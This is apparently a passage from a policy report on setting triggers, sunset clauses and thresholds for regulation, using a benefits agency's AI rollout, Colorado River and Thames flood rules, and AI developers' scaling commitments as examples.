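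Suppose the benefits agency decides that 2,000 wrongful refusals a month would be unacceptable. Under those assumptions, it must act when its figures show about 350 a month. By then, the true number is already 500, and within another year it will reach 2,000.

Responding takes longer as dependence on the system grows, so the trigger has to be set lower as the system spreads. The table is based on the agency's earlier withdrawal times, a harm that doubles every six months, and figures that are three months old.

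| Stage | Time to return the work to people | Trigger as a share of the unacceptable level | Wrongful refusals a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, with 450 caseworkers and the vacant posts still funded | 9 months | 1/4 | 500 |
| 200 caseworkers left, other posts abolished | 15 months | 1/8 | 250 |
| 100 caseworkers left, other posts abolished | 21 months | 1/16 | 125 |

A trigger that was right for the pilot is four times too high by the last stage, so the agency should recalculate it before each expansion. Keeping the vacant posts in the budget would shorten the response by six months, so the trigger could be twice as high.

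A higher trigger is easier to measure. If 125 of the month's 100,000 claims were wrongly refused, a random sample of 8,000 would contain about ten of them, and chance alone would often make the count seven or 13. With a trigger that low, the agency will have false alarms. It can limit the consequences of false alarms by using two triggers. At the lower one, it stops letting caseworkers go and asks for its posts back. At the higher one, it starts to withdraw the system, which takes less time because of those preparations.

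The result is also sensitive to the doubling time. If the agency acts at 350 refusals a month but they double every four months instead of six, they will reach about 4,700 a month before the response is complete. If they grew by a steady 100 a month instead, the agency could wait until its figures showed 500. The agency should calculate the trigger using the fastest growth it considers plausible. If that trigger is below the present level, the agency has already missed the moment to act, and it should not expand the system until it has found a faster way to withdraw.

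### What happens if nobody acts

A trigger needs a default, which is what happens when the date or the measurement arrives and nobody makes a decision.

| Arrangement | What sets it off | Default if nobody acts | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | A date | The rule or permission ends | Legislators renew it automatically, or it lapses through deadlock |
| Scheduled review | A date | The rule stays as it is | The review is late or changes nothing |
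| Automatic trigger | A measurement | The policy changes | The response may be too weak |
| "If-then" commitment | A developer's finding that its AI has reached a set capability | It depends on the developer | The developer can rewrite it |

Regulators seldom use any of these. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (2010), Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen surveyed US environmental, health and safety rules and found only a handful of programmes that both planned to revise their rules and gathered the knowledge to do it well. Air quality was one of the better examples, because the Clean Air Act requires a review of the main standards every five years. Even there, the 1978 limit for lead stayed in force until 2008, when regulators cut it by nine tenths after a court had ordered them to complete a review.

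Sunset clauses have a mixed record of ending laws and agencies. From 1976 onwards, about three dozen US states passed general sunset laws, under which agencies would close unless legislators renewed them. Several states later suspended or repealed those laws. Texas kept its system, and its legislators have abolished several dozen agencies, but most of those they review survive, often with changes. Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire in 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The other two lapsed in 2020 after repeated extensions. The federal ban on assault weapons ended on schedule in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. Such a lapse shows that supporters lacked the votes to renew a measure, but it doesn't show whether the measure worked.

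Dependence makes a sunset clause weaker still. Suppose the benefits agency's permission to use AI expires after two years, when 100 caseworkers remain. Letting it expire would leave 80,000 claims undecided every month, so legislators would renew it whatever the evidence showed. To have a real choice, they would have to vote 21 months before the expiry date, only three months after the system started. The clause could work if the agency had to pass a withdrawal test each year to keep its permission, which would keep the withdrawal time short.

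The rules adopted for the Colorado River in 2007 include an automatic trigger. The US government reduces water deliveries to Arizona and Nevada when its August forecast puts Lake Mead at or below 1,075 feet at the start of the next year. This first happened in August 2021, and the government made the cuts without renegotiating them. The trigger worked as designed, but the lake continued to decline because the cuts were too small. Planners should test the size of a response as carefully as the condition that triggers it.

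### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress

AI developers make "if-then" commitments, promising to take certain precautions if one of their models gains a certain dangerous capability. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, for example, allowed the company to deploy a model that had passed a capability threshold only after the required safeguards were in place.

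Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company would meet it if its models became able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It would also meet the threshold if it were to "observe or expect" progress at double the earlier rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase.

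In autumn 2026, Anthropic warned in an amended prospectus for investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it published its judgement that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day, it amended the prospectus again to say that the company had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

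The trigger calculation supports acting on an expectation. To confirm that research was making two years' progress in one, a company would need about a year of data, and the faster research would continue in the meantime. Lake Mead's trigger also uses a forecast, but the government publishes that forecast and the water levels behind it, whereas outsiders can't check most of Anthropic's evidence. A developer that can declare a threshold met based on its own forecast can also delay the declaration by lowering that forecast. Such a trigger would be easier to trust if the developer published its forecast in advance and an outside body compared it with the results.

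Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The policy commits it to ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its critical AI development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. The policy's stricter measures, such as security strong enough to resist leading states, are recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

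On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. One likely reason for the difference is that smaller-scale research continued. The estimate comes from a model, and the delay may still have been worthwhile, since six more weeks of security work could reduce the risk even if dangerous capabilities are barely postponed. But an official whose plan relies on a pause should ask what work would continue during it.

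### Moving deadlines in Europe and slow starts in the United States

The amendment that postponed the EU's duties for high-risk AI by 16 months came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties were due to start. The European Commission had proposed to start the duties once technical standards were ready, with a latest start date in case they never were. The final law dropped that condition and set later dates.

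Waiting made sense because companies have trouble complying with rules whose technical details are missing. But organisations can keep automating during those 16 months. A benefits agency could dismiss most of its caseworkers before the law required it to have competent people overseeing the system, and would then struggle to find any. When legislators postpone a safeguard, they could add a simpler one in the meantime, such as a ban on cutting staff below the number needed to run the fallback.

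The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. According to the news outlet Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), most of its measures would take 18 months to start. A harm that doubles every six months grows eightfold in that time, so Congress would have to pass the law when the harm was at an eighth of the unacceptable level, or earlier if the new regulator needed time to act. A new regulator has to hire people and write rules, but Congress could shorten the wait by funding that work before it agreed on the regulator's powers.

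### How triggers fail

Measurements can arrive too late. The Environment Agency planned to publish its updated Thames plan in 2022 but published it in April 2023. It had scheduled its next monitoring review for 2025, and *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (Environment Agency, 2023) records that a summary appeared in August 2026. Such delays matter little when the sea rises by a few millimetres a year, but a harm that doubles every six months would quadruple during a one-year delay.

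The organisation that a trigger is meant to constrain may also be able to influence the measurement. If the benefits agency counts wrongful refusals by counting successful appeals, it can lower the figure by making the appeal form longer. The problem is subtler in the Thames plan. The Environment Agency intends to stop closing the barrier for smaller river floods, which will keep it below 50 closures a year for longer. The change is legitimate because fewer closures leave more time for maintenance, but it increases the flood risk in parts of west London, where the Environment Agency says it will work with communities on other protection. The number of closures would not reflect that added risk, so planners need a second measurement that would get worse if someone improved the first in a way that harmed others.

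An organisation approaching a threshold can also rewrite it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has had nine versions since 2023, five of them in 2026. Until February 2026, the company promised to keep the risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It argues that it dropped this commitment because, if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders regard the change as a broken promise, and that some now consider such commitments worthless.

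Anthropic's argument about competition may be correct, and some of the nine versions may be ordinary improvements. But competition was foreseeable in 2023, and a commitment that gives way to it offers little protection when protection is most needed. An organisation can make its thresholds harder to loosen by requiring an outside body to approve the change, or by delaying the change until after the next review, while remaining free to tighten them at once.

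Finally, a trigger achieves nothing if the people who see it cannot act. Utah's medical licensing board could ask the state to suspend an AI prescribing pilot but could not suspend it itself. Anthropic has a trust meant to hold the company to its mission, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. On the Thames, the Environment Agency needs money, and it depends on landowners and councils to raise many of the walls. Its *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* puts the whole plan at £16.2 billion up to 2100, including a replacement for the barrier, but the officials quoted in August 2026 expected a new barrier alone to cost at least £20 billion. The figures may use different years' prices, but a planner should still check that someone has set aside the money for a response before relying on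 it.

### The case against frequent revision

Frequent rule changes can discourage organizations from preparing to comply. A supplier is less likely to build an export tool, and an agency less likely to train staff in oversight, if the rule requiring it may disappear in two years. American wind developers added about 13 gigawatts of capacity in 2012, when a federal tax credit was about to expire, and only about 1 gigawatt in 2013, although Congress renewed the credit in early January. Part of the fall occurred because the expiry date had led developers to rush to finish projects in 2012. The EU's postponement may also discourage early preparation, since companies that prepared for August 2026 spent money that their slower competitors did not.

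Each revision also gives interested parties another chance to lobby. In *The Sun Also Rises* (2006), the legal scholar Rebecca Kysar argued that temporary tax provisions let legislators repeatedly seek support from those who want the provisions renewed. An AI supplier can send lawyers to every review of a benefits system, while people who have lost their benefits usually can't. A rule fixed for ten years may protect them better than one that officials reopen every two years, even if it is somewhat out of date.

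These objections apply most strongly when every part of a plan can change at each review. The Thames plan sets the heights of the walls and lets only the dates move, so a developer who builds beside the river knows how high the wall will eventually be. Under Lake Mead's rules, farmers knew years in advance how much water they would lose at each lake level. But planners who set the response in advance may choose the wrong one, as they did when they made the Colorado cuts too small.

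The benefits agency could follow the same approach by publishing its triggers and the response to each when it invites bids. Suppliers could then include the risk of withdrawal in their prices, and the agency would use each review mainly to check whether the measurements and response times were still correct. It would reconsider the responses only if a rehearsal showed that they did not work.
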